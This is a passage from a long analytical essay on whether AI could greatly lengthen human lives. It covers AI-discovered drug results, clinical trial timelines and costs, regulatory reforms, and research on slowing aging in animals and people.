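When the target is right, though, a better molecule can help patients a great deal. Zasocitinib blocks the same enzyme as an older psoriasis drug, deucravacitinib. In a direct comparison, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) attributes the difference to a closer fit to the enzyme and a longer-lasting effect. Better design could similarly improve heart disease or cancer drugs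 whose targets doctors already trust.

AI might also learn to choose better targets. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth expects this to improve results in phases 2 and 3, and many companies are working on it. Insilico tested its software by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies pursued afterwards. The test is sensible, but it measures how well the software predicts researchers' interests. Researchers are often wrong, so if the software predicted their choices perfectly, its targets would fail as often as theirs.

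Trials in patients are a stricter test, and few AI-chosen targets have been through one. BenevolentAI's target for eczema failed. TNIK has had promising results in one small trial, and phase 3 will provide more evidence.

The record also reflects old technology. Insilico's software picked TNIK in 2019, and most drugs with phase 2 results date from the same period or earlier. The 40% success rate is therefore weak evidence about what the AI of 2026 can do, and even weaker evidence about the system Amodei has in mind, which would design and run its own experiments. A target that AI chose today would produce its first phase 2 results in about 2031 if it moved at rentosertib's pace. If AI raised the true phase 2 success rate from 40% to 70%, about 20 results would probably be enough to show it.

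### What the record implies for deaths

Ren and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.8 in every 100,000 Americans develop IPF each year, or about 23,000 people. If the number of patients is roughly stable, no more than that can die of it each year. About 3.1 million Americans die annually, so a drug that prevented every death from IPF would reduce deaths by at most 0.75% and raise life expectancy by about a month. In Jones's model, corrected for death rates that rise with age, that gain would increase the acceptable extinction risk from 4.88% to 4.93%.

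The number of cases is uncertain. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the phase 2a trial, estimates that there are about 5 million patients worldwide and that they survive three to four years on average. Those figures would imply up to 1.7 million deaths a year, or 2.7% of all deaths. They would also make the disease at least twice as common worldwide as in the United States, which is hard to believe because the world's population is younger and IPF mostly affects people over 60.

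Halving American deaths would take nearly 70 drugs, each preventing every death from a different disease as deadly as IPF. The other two drugs in late trials would contribute almost nothing, because psoriasis seldom kills and asthma causes only about 0.1% of American deaths.

Insilico hopes rentosertib will do much more. Zhavoronkov calls IPF a "gateway indication" and thinks TNIK may play a part in more than 60 conditions and in aging. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate that organ scarring contributes to as many as 45% of deaths in industrialised countries. Preventing all those deaths would add about six years to life expectancy, nearly as much as Jones's halved death rate. But scarring often results from other damage, such as that caused by a heart attack or years of heavy drinking, and stopping the scarring wouldn't undo that damage. When Ren and colleagues wrote, no drug aimed specifically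 at scarring had passed clinical trials for chronic kidney disease. Insilico acknowledges that its laboratory findings don't establish rentosertib as a treatment for aging.

A rough calculation based on the record of AI-discovered drugs suggests that AI might add roughly two years to American life expectancy by 2100. The calculation assumes that AI's advantage in phase 1 is real, so that 75% more drugs succeed, and that this applies to every new drug. It also assumes that medical treatment accounts for half of the fall in death rates, as it did for coronary disease between 1980 and 2000. Death rates would then fall by about 1.0% a year, instead of the 0.73% projected by the Social Security Trustees.

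That leaves out the extra drugs that companies could test because discovery is faster. Insilico alone has produced 31 candidates, and regulators have cleared 13 of them for human trials. But halving American death rates by 2050 would require them to fall by 2.8% a year. If all of the acceleration came from new treatments, those treatments would have to reduce deaths nearly seven times as fast as in the Trustees' projection.

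## Clinical trials as a limit on speed

New drugs usually take eight to ten years to get from the first human test to approval. AI can speed up the planning and paperwork, but researchers also have to wait for patients to join a trial and then for the drug to make a measurable difference. A drug that shrinks tumours can reach approval in less than three years, while a single trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's can take nine.

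### Time, cost and success at each stage

Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage of testing between 2014 and 2023. The table also includes average times for successful drugs, published by the American industry group BIO, and median costs per trial, published by Linda Martin and colleagues in 2017.

| Stage | Average time | Median cost of one trial | Share of drugs that pass |
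|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | $3.4 million | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | $8.6 million | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | $21.4 million | 55% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | – | 92% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | – | 6.7% |

At these rates, companies have to start testing about 15 drugs for each one that wins approval. Trial costs vary widely around the medians. For drugs approved in 2015 and 2016, the main trials cost from under $5 million, for a handful of patients with a rare disease, to $347 million.

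Drug development isn't getting faster. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 8.3 years for 405 drugs approved in the United States between 2010 and 2020. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) puts the median at 10 years in 2025. These reports use different methods, but a study described in AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026) used one method for the whole period. It found that the median time from first human test to insurance coverage in the United States was 9.0 years for drugs approved from 2014 to 2017 and 9.35 years for those approved from 2021 to 2024.

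So far, AI seems to have improved success rates rather than speed. In *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) compared AI-enabled drugs at small companies with other drugs at similar companies. The AI-enabled drugs had a 75% success rate in phase 1, well above that of the other drugs, but did about as well as them in phase 2. The sample was small, but the comparison is fairer than the earlier comparisons with all drugs.

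### What AI can shorten

The time between trials is the easiest to cut. Companies spend it analysing results, planning the next trial and negotiating contracts with hospitals. According to Business Wire, these gaps added up to about 17 months per drug, down from a peak of 32 in 2022. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they then grew by three months.

Recruitment takes longer. It rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). If each of three trials takes that long to fill, and regulators take a year to review the results, a ten-year programme divides up roughly like this:

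| Part of the programme | Time | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between trials | 20 months | Remove most of them |
| Recruitment | 49 months | Find eligible patients in medical records |
| Regulatory review | 12 months | Help write and check the application |
| Treatment, follow-up and analysis | 39 months | Speed up only the analysis |

If AI eliminated the gaps and halved the time spent on recruitment and review, trials would take about six years instead of ten. That would be a big improvement, but far less than a tenfold speedup. Shortening trials further would require shorter follow-up or fewer patients.

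### A perfect molecule found in January 2027

Suppose AI finds a molecule in January 2027 that works and has no serious side effects. Nobody knows this yet, so it still has to go through trials. The ordinary timeline below uses the average times from the first table. The accelerated timeline copies sotorasib, a lung cancer drug that *Accelerating Drug Development* (Smith, Hart and colleagues) describes as a speed record in oncology, at about 2.8 years from first patient to approval. Both allow a year for animal tests and manufacturing before the first human test. The emergency timeline copies Moderna's Covid vaccine.

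| Step | Ordinary rules | Accelerated approval | Emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human test | January 2028 | January 2028 | March 2027 |
| Main trial begins | Late 2033 | Early 2029 | July 2027 |
| Company applies for approval | Spring 2037 | Mid-2030 | November 2027 |
| Patients can get the drug | Mid-2038 | Late 2030 | December 2027 |

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm the benefit later. Few drugs reach approval as quickly as sotorasib did. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical drug takes 9.1 years and that accelerated approval shortens this by about three years, which would put approval in early 2034.

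Most drugs wouldn't qualify for the emergency route. American law reserves it for threats such as epidemics and chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, so it wouldn't cover a treatment for heart disease.

Deaths don't fall as soon as regulators approve a drug, either. The first statin, a cholesterol drug that prevents heart attacks, reached the American market in 1987. Sixteen years later, only about 18% of Americans over 40 were taking a statin. A drug found in 2027 and approved in 2038 might not reach most of its patients until around 2050. A 20-year delay is therefore realistic, and it would lower Jones's risk cutoff from 29.0% to 22.6%.

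### The Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus on January 11, 2020. Moderna and American government researchers had settled on a vaccine design by January 13. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of the more than eleven months it took to get the vaccine authorized.

| | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
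| First volunteer | March 16, 2020 | April 23, 2020 |
| Main trial begins | July 27, 2020 | July 27, 2020 |
| Participants in the main trial | 30,420 | 43,548 |
| Covid cases on placebo | 185 | 162 |
| Covid cases on vaccine | 11 | 8 |
| American emergency authorisation | December 18, 2020 | December 11, 2020 |
| Full American approval | January 2022 | August 2021 |

Nine months, the figure Amodei cites, is also how long Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took to go from its first volunteer to authorisation. The trials were very large, so the speed didn't come from testing fewer people.

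The Covid vaccine trials were fast partly because the virus was spreading quickly. About 1.3% of Moderna's placebo group caught Covid in roughly two months of follow-up. If the virus had spread a tenth as fast, the same trial would have needed about 20 months to count as many cases. Infections also show up within days, and the vaccines prevented about 95% of them, so the difference between the groups was obvious.

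Governments removed most of the financial risk, so companies could start each trial phase before the previous one had finished, and make millions of doses before knowing whether the vaccine worked. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, had committed about $18 billion to vaccines and treatments by the end of 2020. Researchers had also spent years studying mRNA and related coronaviruses, and knew how to stabilise the spike protein used in the vaccines.

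Even so, more Americans died of Covid in 2021 than in 2020 (about 417,000, compared with 351,000). The vaccines saved many lives, but doses were scarce at first, millions of people refused them, and new variants spread faster. It took until August for half the population to be fully vaccinated.

### Diseases that take years

An Alzheimer's prevention trial called A4 shows how long a trial can take when the outcome it measures takes years to appear. Researchers began recruiting in 2014 and took more than three years to find 1,169 people aged 65 to 85 who had no symptoms but had amyloid, a protein linked to the disease, in their brains. Each participant then received the drug solanezumab or a placebo for four and a half years. In 2023, the researchers reported that the drug didn't slow mental decline.

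Heart trials need more people. SELECT, a trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide, followed 17,604 people with heart disease and took almost five years, from 2018 to 2023. The drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, counted together, by 20%. Cardiovascular deaths alone fell by 15%, but the margin of error ran from a 29% reduction to a 1% increase, so even a trial this large couldn't settle whether the drug prevented such deaths.

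### Do better drugs need smaller trials?

The statistics support Amodei's claim that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. If half the patients get a placebo and the drug prevents a share r of deaths, the number of deaths a trial needs to observe is roughly:

deaths needed = 42/(ln(1 − r))²

This gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit. For patients with a 2% chance of dying each year, the formula implies:

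| Deaths the drug prevents | Deaths the trial must observe | Patients needed for a three-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,790 | 66,000 |
| 20% | 840 | 16,000 |
| 50% | 87 | 1,900 |
| 90% | 8 | 240 |

If a drug prevented 90% of deaths, researchers could instead follow about 720 patients for one year. They would want more patients, because small trials miss rare side effects. To have a 95% chance of seeing a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, they need to treat about 3,000 people.

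Some approvals fit Amodei's argument well. Brown and colleagues report that the lung cancer drug osimertinib took 984 days from first human test to accelerated approval. The cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor took 1,043 days without accelerated approval, while the same company's earlier drugs for the disease each took more than 2,000 days. Experience with the disease probably also helped speed up elexacaftor.

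But a powerful drug is quick to test only if patients would otherwise get worse soon. A three-year trial in 60-year-olds would show no benefit from a pill that prevents Alzheimer's at 80, and in 78-year-olds the pill might come too late to help. Amodei's argument is therefore convincing for treating advanced cancer but much less so for preventing the slow diseases of old age.

### Eroom's law

Sceptics also point out that better research tools haven't made drug development more productive in the past. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has halved roughly every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend **Eroom's law** in 2012. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's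 law on the exponential improvement of computer chips.

Scannell estimates that the number of molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The number of new drugs per dollar kept falling nonetheless. Scannell blamed several things, including stricter regulators and the growing stock of good, cheap medicines that any new drug has to beat, both of which will also be problems for AI drug development.

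Scannell and others reported in 2020 that the decline in drug R&D productivity described by Eroom's law had stopped around 2010, and that productivity had since risen a little. The law measures the cost of developing drugs, not the time it takes or the lives they save.

AI could prevent a great deal of wasted effort if it predicted, before human trials, the biological problems that make drugs fail. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden et al., 2026) reviewed six decades of research and found that 80% to 91% of drugs entering human trials had failed. Biological problems, such as toxicity or ineffectiveness, caused 77% of the failures. Several of the researchers work for groups that oppose animal testing or companies that sell alternatives to it, but the failure rates they found are close to Norstella's.

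### The weak-links argument

Jones's 2026 work gives a general reason why even a very capable AI might be slow to speed up medicine. When a process has several essential steps, the slowest ones, which he calls **weak links**, limit the whole. He takes the idea partly from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed by a faulty rubber seal even though its other parts worked.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express this with a formula for total output Y from tasks Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

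Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The parameter σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, output can never exceed that of the scarcest task, even if every other task becomes infinitely productive.

If σ is one-half, the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, which is also how the speeds of consecutive steps combine. If discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes ten, the whole process takes 14. Even if AI made discovery instantaneous, the process would still take ten years, making it only 1.4 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, the whole process would have to take 1.4 years, so trials would have to shrink to about a year.

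The argument applies to time, which adds up across stages, but not to success rates, which multiply. If AI raised the phase 2 success rate from 28% to 56%, twice as many drugs would reach patients, even if every trial took as long as before. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) describes research as a product of four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing a solution and testing it. He warns that a bottleneck at any stage holds back the rest, but in a pure product, doubling any one factor doubles the result.

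Companies can also test many drugs at once. AI could in principle find a century's worth of drugs in a few years, and they would all arrive about a decade later. Amodei's "compressed century" could then happen after a delay, even if no trial got shorter.

Running more trials at once would require more volunteers, and only about 7% of American cancer patients currently join a treatment trial. Ten times as many trials of the same size would need about 70% of them. Some discoveries also depend on the results of earlier trials. For example, if a drug removes amyloid from patients' brains and they still decline, researchers learn something about Alzheimer's that they couldn't have learned any other way, and they need that result before they can develop the next drug.

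In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth in the overall economy accelerates slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks economists and AI optimists disagree largely because economists treat weak links as serious constraints. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's argument by the managing editor of the journal that published it, suggests that better health could matter more than growth. But medicine has weak links too, and human trials are an obvious one.

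### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers can avoid a slow trial by using a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size. This works if the surrogate reliably predicts what happens to patients. The amount of HIV in the blood is a reliable predictor, which is why new AIDS drugs could reach patients so quickly in the 1990s.

Relying on other surrogates has killed patients. Doctors in the 1980s gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial called CAST, 63 of about 750 patients given either of two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of about 750 given placebo.

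More often, a drug improves the surrogate but little else. A 2024 study in *JAMA* found that later trials had shown longer or better life for only 20 of the 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. The cancer drug sotorasib received accelerated approval because tumours shrank in about 36% of patients. In a later trial, patients lived about as long on sotorasib as on an older chemotherapy, although the trial wasn't designed to detect a difference in survival. In 2023, regulators declined to grant sotorasib full approval.

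AI might find better surrogate endpoints by searching for patterns across thousands of measurements. Testing them would not always take decades, because researchers have kept blood samples and scans from old trials with known outcomes. But a surrogate can work for one type of drug and fail for another. An AI-designed drug that acts in a completely new way would be the hardest to judge from old data.

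### Simulated patients

Researchers can also use AI to predict how each patient would have fared on placebo. These predictions, often called **digital twins**, let a trial give the placebo to fewer people. The number of patients needed falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes.

In 2025, researchers from the company Unlearn.AI and the drug maker AbbVie tried this on data from a finished Alzheimer's trial. The correlations between predicted and actual outcomes were 0.30 to 0.39, which would have allowed a trial 9% to 15% smaller. Halving a trial would require a correlation of about 0.71. The predictions don't shorten follow-up, so the time saved comes mainly from faster recruitment.

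Simulating the effect of a new drug is much harder, because no data exist on people who have taken it. Simulation works best where scientists already understand the biology. In 2008, American regulators accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of automatic insulin pumps, but companies still had to test the pumps on people. Nobody has a comparably reliable model of Alzheimer's or of a whole aging body.

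### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have started to remove some of the delays they control. The biggest change at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came in February 2026, when Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally require one main trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two main trials. Makary ran the FDA at the time and has since left.

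The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials matters most for common diseases, according to AJMC, since drugs for cancer and rare diseases often needed only one trial already. That makes it more relevant to overall death rates than most reforms. But companies often run their two main trials at the same time, so dropping one reduces the money and volunteers needed more than it saves time. It also raises the risk of approving a useless drug, which has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

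That same month, the FDA published draft guidance for treatments tailored to individual patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the approach, which is meant for cases where a conventional trial is hardly possible. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone, about six months after his diagnosis. Such treatments can save lives, but each one helps very few people. Critics quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* said the framework lacked detail.

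Another programme, Operation Trialblazer, tries to get drugs into human testing sooner. It will pair drug companies with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Bilodeau (2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*) questions whether the programme is enough to help the United States catch up with China, where trials have been gaining ground. At the end of September, the American health department launched a further experiment to cut the time and cost of trials (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*).

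Other countries are also competing to start trials sooner. China's regulator said in 2025 that it would review some trial applications within 30 working days, half the previous limit. Britain set a target of cutting trial set-up time from about 250 days to 150. If a drug needs three trials in a row, saving 100 days on each would bring approval forward by about ten months.

Earlier reforms give reason for caution about how much time the new ones will save. In the study AJMC describes, American drugs approved from 2021 to 2024 through faster routes, such as accelerated approval and priority review, took a median of 9.35 years to reach patients with insurance coverage, compared with 9.22 years for drugs approved through the standard route. This doesn't prove that the faster routes save no time, because companies may use them for drugs that are harder to test. Brown and colleagues adjusted for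 some of the differences between drugs and found that accelerated approval saved three years, but they studied an earlier group of drugs.

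## Slowing aging itself

No trial has shown that any treatment slows aging in people. Rapamycin, the best-tested drug, makes mice live roughly a fifth longer, but it seems to delay the rise in their death rates with age without making it less steep. Lifespans of 150 or 1,400 years would require a treatment that slows or stops that rise.

### Why bodies age

Biologists disagree about why death rates rise with age. One view is that cells accumulate damage faster than the body repairs it. Stephen Kritchevsky, who would lead a planned trial of the diabetes drug metformin, said in an interview summarised by MedPath that this accumulation "is essentially what aging is".

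Another view is that the body ages because it loses control of processes it could still run properly. The Harvard biologist David Sinclair argues that DNA stays mostly intact, but the chemical marks that determine which genes each cell uses become blurred (Griffin, 2026, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*). If he is right, resetting the marks could fix many problems at once, but if damage matters more, medicine has to repair many different things in every organ. Resetting the marks wouldn't remove mutations or bring back dead brain cells, so a complete treatment might have to both reset the marks and repair damage.

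Evolutionary theory explains why some species age faster than others. Most wild mice die of cold, hunger or predators within about a year, so a gene that gives mice cancer at age three hardly affects how many offspring they have. If the same gene helps young mice breed, it will spread. In species that face fewer dangers, more animals reach old age, so genes that keep them healthy for longer are more likely to spread. Steven Austad, who bet that somebody already alive would reach 150, found in the 1990s that opossums on an island with few predators aged more slowly than those on the mainland.

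Death rates double about every four months in laboratory mice and every seven years in people, a 20-fold difference between two mammals with mostly the same genes. Evolution can therefore greatly slow aging, but it did so over tens of millions of years by changing how the whole body develops. Doctors would have to treat adults whose bodies have already developed.

### Animals whose death rates barely rise

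The naked mole-rat, a mouse-sized African rodent, may not follow the Gompertz law. Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein (2018), in *Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws by not increasing with age*, analysed more than 3,000 records from a colony kept by Calico, an aging-research company owned by Google's parent. They found no rise in the death rate with age and called the species a "non-aging mammal".

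Dammann, Scherag and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on 'Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws'*, thought this was premature. The colony had expanded after 2007, so researchers had observed 87% of the animals for eight years or less, and only 23 for 18 years or more. The data also contained no deaths between 1978 and early 2008, because the researchers had included only animals that were alive after that period. To test how much this omission could matter, Dammann and colleagues deleted the early deaths from their own records of a related species, and median survival rose from 8.0 to 10.8 years.

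Calico's researchers replied in *Response to comment on 'Naked mole-rat mortality rates defy Gompertzian laws'* (Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein, 2019) that excluding the disputed years didn't change the result. They then added five years of data in *Five years later, with double the demographic data, naked mole-rat mortality rates* (Ruby, Smith and Buffenstein, 2024). Among 6,893 animals, the death rate still didn't rise with age, and an estimated 55.5% would survive to age 35. Damaraland mole-rats, which the company kept in similar conditions, died at a higher rate as they aged, so good care alone doesn't explain the result.

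The new data address the objection about missing deaths better than the one about old animals, because few animals were observed at old ages. Only 174 were still under observation at 14 and a half years, and only ten after the last recorded death, at nearly 31 years. Aging could still begin late in life, but these animals can live far longer than the 8.4-year maximum normally expected for a rodent of their size.

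A constant death rate gives a long life only if it is also low, and Bostrom's 1,400 years requires an extremely low one. Survival of 55.5% to age 35 implies that about 1.7% of adult naked mole-rats die each year, which is the death rate of a 68-year-old in the earlier example population. People with that death rate throughout life would live 59 years on average.

Some tortoises and turtles also seem to age very slowly. A 2022 study of zoo records for 52 species found slow or negligible aging in about three-quarters of them. But zoos protect animals from many causes of death, and short studies can miss a gradual rise in death rates with age. Decades of fieldwork on painted turtles, published in 2016, showed that older ones died at higher rates, though biologists had once thought the species didn't age.

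### Rapamycin and other drugs in mice

The best evidence about drugs comes from the Interventions Testing Program, run by the US National Institute on Aging (NIA). It uses genetically mixed mice, because a drug that extends life in one inbred strain might only be correcting that strain's weaknesses. It also repeats each experiment at three laboratories. *Acarbose, 17-α-estradiol, and nordihydroguaiaretic acid extend mouse lifespan preferentially in males* describes this design and shows that some drugs work mainly in one sex.

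Rapamycin works in both. The drug, which doctors use to suppress transplant patients' immune systems, blocks mTOR, a protein that promotes cell growth when food is plentiful. In 2009 the programme reported that mice lived longer even if they started taking it at 20 months old, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people. *Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* reports that higher doses worked better, and that treated mice had less disease in the heart, liver and tendons, among other organs. This suggests that the drug does more than prevent cancer, which kills most laboratory mice.

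Researchers have also tried adding other drugs:

| Treatment | Increase in median lifespan | Does the second drug help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin | 18% in females | – |
| Rapamycin and metformin | Up to 26% in females, 23% in males | Not clearly |
| Rapamycin and acarbose | 20% in females at two laboratories, 27% at all three | Yes in males, not clearly in females |
| Rapamycin and trametinib | 35% in females, 27% in males | Yes in both |

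Acarbose is a diabetes drug that slows starch digestion. The figures for females on rapamycin alone and with acarbose are from *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril*. *Targeting multiple hallmarks of mammalian aging with combinations of interventions* reports the extra benefit in males. A German team outside the American programme tested the combination with trametinib, a cancer drug, and published the result in 2025.

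In 2016, Michael Garratt and colleagues pooled 48 studies of treatments that reduce mTOR activity to see whether the treatments slowed the rise in death rates with age or only lowered the rates. In nematode worms, death rates climbed more slowly. In mice, the climb started later but was just as steep, which is nearly the same as a proportional cut at every age. Eating less did slow the climb in mice.

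Rapamycin's 18% lifespan gain in mice implies quite different gains for people depending on how it is applied. If human lifespans also grew by 18%, life expectancy in the example population would rise by 14 years. The alternative is to apply the same cut in death rates. Female mice on the drug lived about 160 days longer, and since their death rates double every four months, that is equivalent to cutting death rates by about 60% at every age. The same cut in people would add only nine years. In Jones's model, corrected for death rates that rise with age, the risk cutoff would be about 12% with the larger gain and 10% with the smaller one.

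### Caloric restriction in monkeys

Caloric restriction means eating less without becoming malnourished. In a 2024 experiment with 960 genetically varied mice, those that ate 40% less lived 36% longer. Teams at the University of Wisconsin and the National Institute on Aging (NIA) began testing a 30% restriction in rhesus monkeys in the late 1980s.

| | Wisconsin | NIA |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 76 | 121 |
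| Food for the comparison group | As much as they wanted | Limited to prevent obesity |
| Type of diet | Purified ingredients | Natural ingredients |
| Effect on survival | Fewer deaths from age-related causes | No significant improvement |

*Will calorie restriction work in humans?* gives early results from the Wisconsin monkey study. Age-related diseases had killed 37% of the comparison group and 13% of the monkeys on restricted diets. When the researchers counted all deaths, including those from injuries, bloat and anaesthesia, the difference could have been due to chance. Leaving out such deaths could bias the comparison, because a restricted diet might make a monkey more likely to die under anaesthesia. In 2014, however, the team reported a significant benefit for deaths from all causes.

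*Requirements for essential micronutrients during caloric restriction and fasting* reports that the NIA study found no such benefit, although the restricted monkeys had healthier blood sugar and cholesterol. Four of them lived past 40, an exceptional age for the species, but so did one monkey in the comparison group.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the NIA's comparison group was already on a mild diet. *How Much Should We Weigh for a Long and Healthy Life Span?* notes that at age 17, male monkeys in Wisconsin weighed about 12% more than those at the NIA. The food also differed. The NIA's natural ingredients may have contained other beneficial substances, according to *Mechanisms of Lifespan Regulation by Calorie Restriction and Intermittent Fasting*. The two teams later compared their data in *Caloric restriction improves health and survival of rhesus monkeys* (Mattison,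 2017) and concluded that restriction helps monkeys, depending on their diet and the age they start.

The Wisconsin result may therefore show mostly that overeating shortens lives, in which case people who are already slim would gain little from eating less. Neither study had enough monkeys to tell whether calorie restriction slowed the rise in death rates with age or only lowered their level.

### Why gains in mice may shrink in people

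Long-lived species may already have many of the protections that drugs give mice. Ruby and colleagues use a formula that predicts a mammal's maximum lifespan in years from its body mass m in grams:

maximum lifespan = 4.88 · m^0.153

Based on body mass, the predicted maximum lifespan is about eight years for a 30-gram mouse and 27 for a 70-kilogram person. Mice live up to about four years, half the prediction. The longest human life on record, 122 years, is 4.5 times the prediction, close to the naked mole-rat's ratio of 4.8. Humans already age unusually slowly for a mammal, so the easy improvements may be gone.

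Laron syndrome, a rare inherited disorder in which the body can't respond to growth hormone, allows a more direct comparison between mice and people. Mice with the same defect live up to about 40% longer than normal. People with the syndrome seldom get cancer or diabetes, but researchers who followed a group of them in Ecuador found no sign that they lived longer than their relatives. Many died in accidents or of alcohol-related causes, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but a 40% gain would have been hard to miss.

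Results can also vary within one species. *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* cites one experiment in which rapamycin lengthened the lives of nematode worms by 9% and another in which it increased their maximum lifespan by 29%.

### Partial reprogramming

In 2006, the biologist Shinya Yamanaka turned adult cells into stem cells by switching on four genes. A body can't survive if its heart cells turn into stem cells, so researchers now try **partial reprogramming**, which switches the genes on only briefly. They hope to make old cells work like young ones without changing their type.

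The first evidence that this could lengthen life came from mice with a disease that resembles premature aging. *Reprogramming* reports that treated mice lived a median of 24 weeks and untreated ones 18. Those mice were so abnormal that the result showed little about ordinary aging. When the same group treated normal mice for up to ten months, the chemistry of several tissues became more youthful, but the study gave no lifespan data, according to *The long and winding road of reprogramming-induced rejuvenation*.

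The most striking result in normal animals is from Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes*. They gave three of the four genes to male mice aged 124 weeks, an age by which most mice have died, and the median remaining lifespan rose by 109%. Because the animals had only about two months left, the gain was much smaller than the doubled lifespan Amodei describes. *Targeting multiple hallmarks* puts it at 6% of total lifespan.

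For an 80-year-old with 8.6 years left, a 109% increase in remaining life would add about nine years, while a 6% increase in an 80-year life would add about five. Because the experiment followed only very old mice, it can't show whether the treatment lowered their death rate once or slowed its rise. *Cognitive rejuvenation in old rats by hippocampal OSKM gene therapy*, by contrast, describes middle-aged mice whose memory improved after reprogramming but who lived no longer.

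### Trials in people

The first human trial of partial reprogramming began in 2026, in patients with damaged optic nerves. Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company co-founded by Sinclair, announced in January that American regulators had cleared the trial of its gene therapy, ER-100. A virus carries the same three genes into the eye, where they switch on only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline. According to *World-first* (Ledford, 2026), the company had treated its first patient by June and plans to include up to 12 people with glaucoma.

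The first results arrived in October. Park (2026), *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, reports that the treatment appeared safe in three patients and that two showed early signs of better vision. Лищук (2026), *Эпигенетическое восстановление нейронов сетчатки выполнили первым пациентам с глаукомой*, reports that after 56 days those two patients could detect noticeably fainter light in at least 28% of the spots tested. None of the three had a serious side effect, and the next patients will get triple the dose.

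These results are encouraging about safety, but the trial had no comparison group, and people often do better on vision tests with practice. Cancer is the main long-term worry, and 56 days is too short to rule it out. Researchers chose the eye partly because a side effect there is less likely to kill the patient. The company's chief scientist told Ledford that it isn't attempting whole-body rejuvenation yet. Better eyesight would hardly change the death rate.

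A trial called TAME is designed to test metformin against aging as a whole, but it hasn't started. *The TAME Trial*, from AFAR, the charity organising it, describes a plan to follow more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and see whether the drug delays heart disease, cancer and dementia. AFAR is still raising money for the trial, which MedPath estimates will cost $45 million to $70 million. No company has much reason to pay for it because metformin is a cheap generic drug. The scientific case is also weaker than the publicity suggests, because metformin on its own didn't significantly lengthen life in the American mouse programme. Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (2026) describes a review that still lists two open problems, which are identifying whom the drug might help and measuring the benefit.

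Human trials of rapamycin and similar drugs have been disappointing so far. In 2019, a drug that blocks the same protein as rapamycin failed to prevent respiratory illness in a phase 3 trial of about 1,000 older people. A smaller trial called PEARL gave 114 people low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. Rapamycin didn't reduce the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, although women on the higher dose gained some muscle. Neither trial was large or long enough to detect a change in lifespan.

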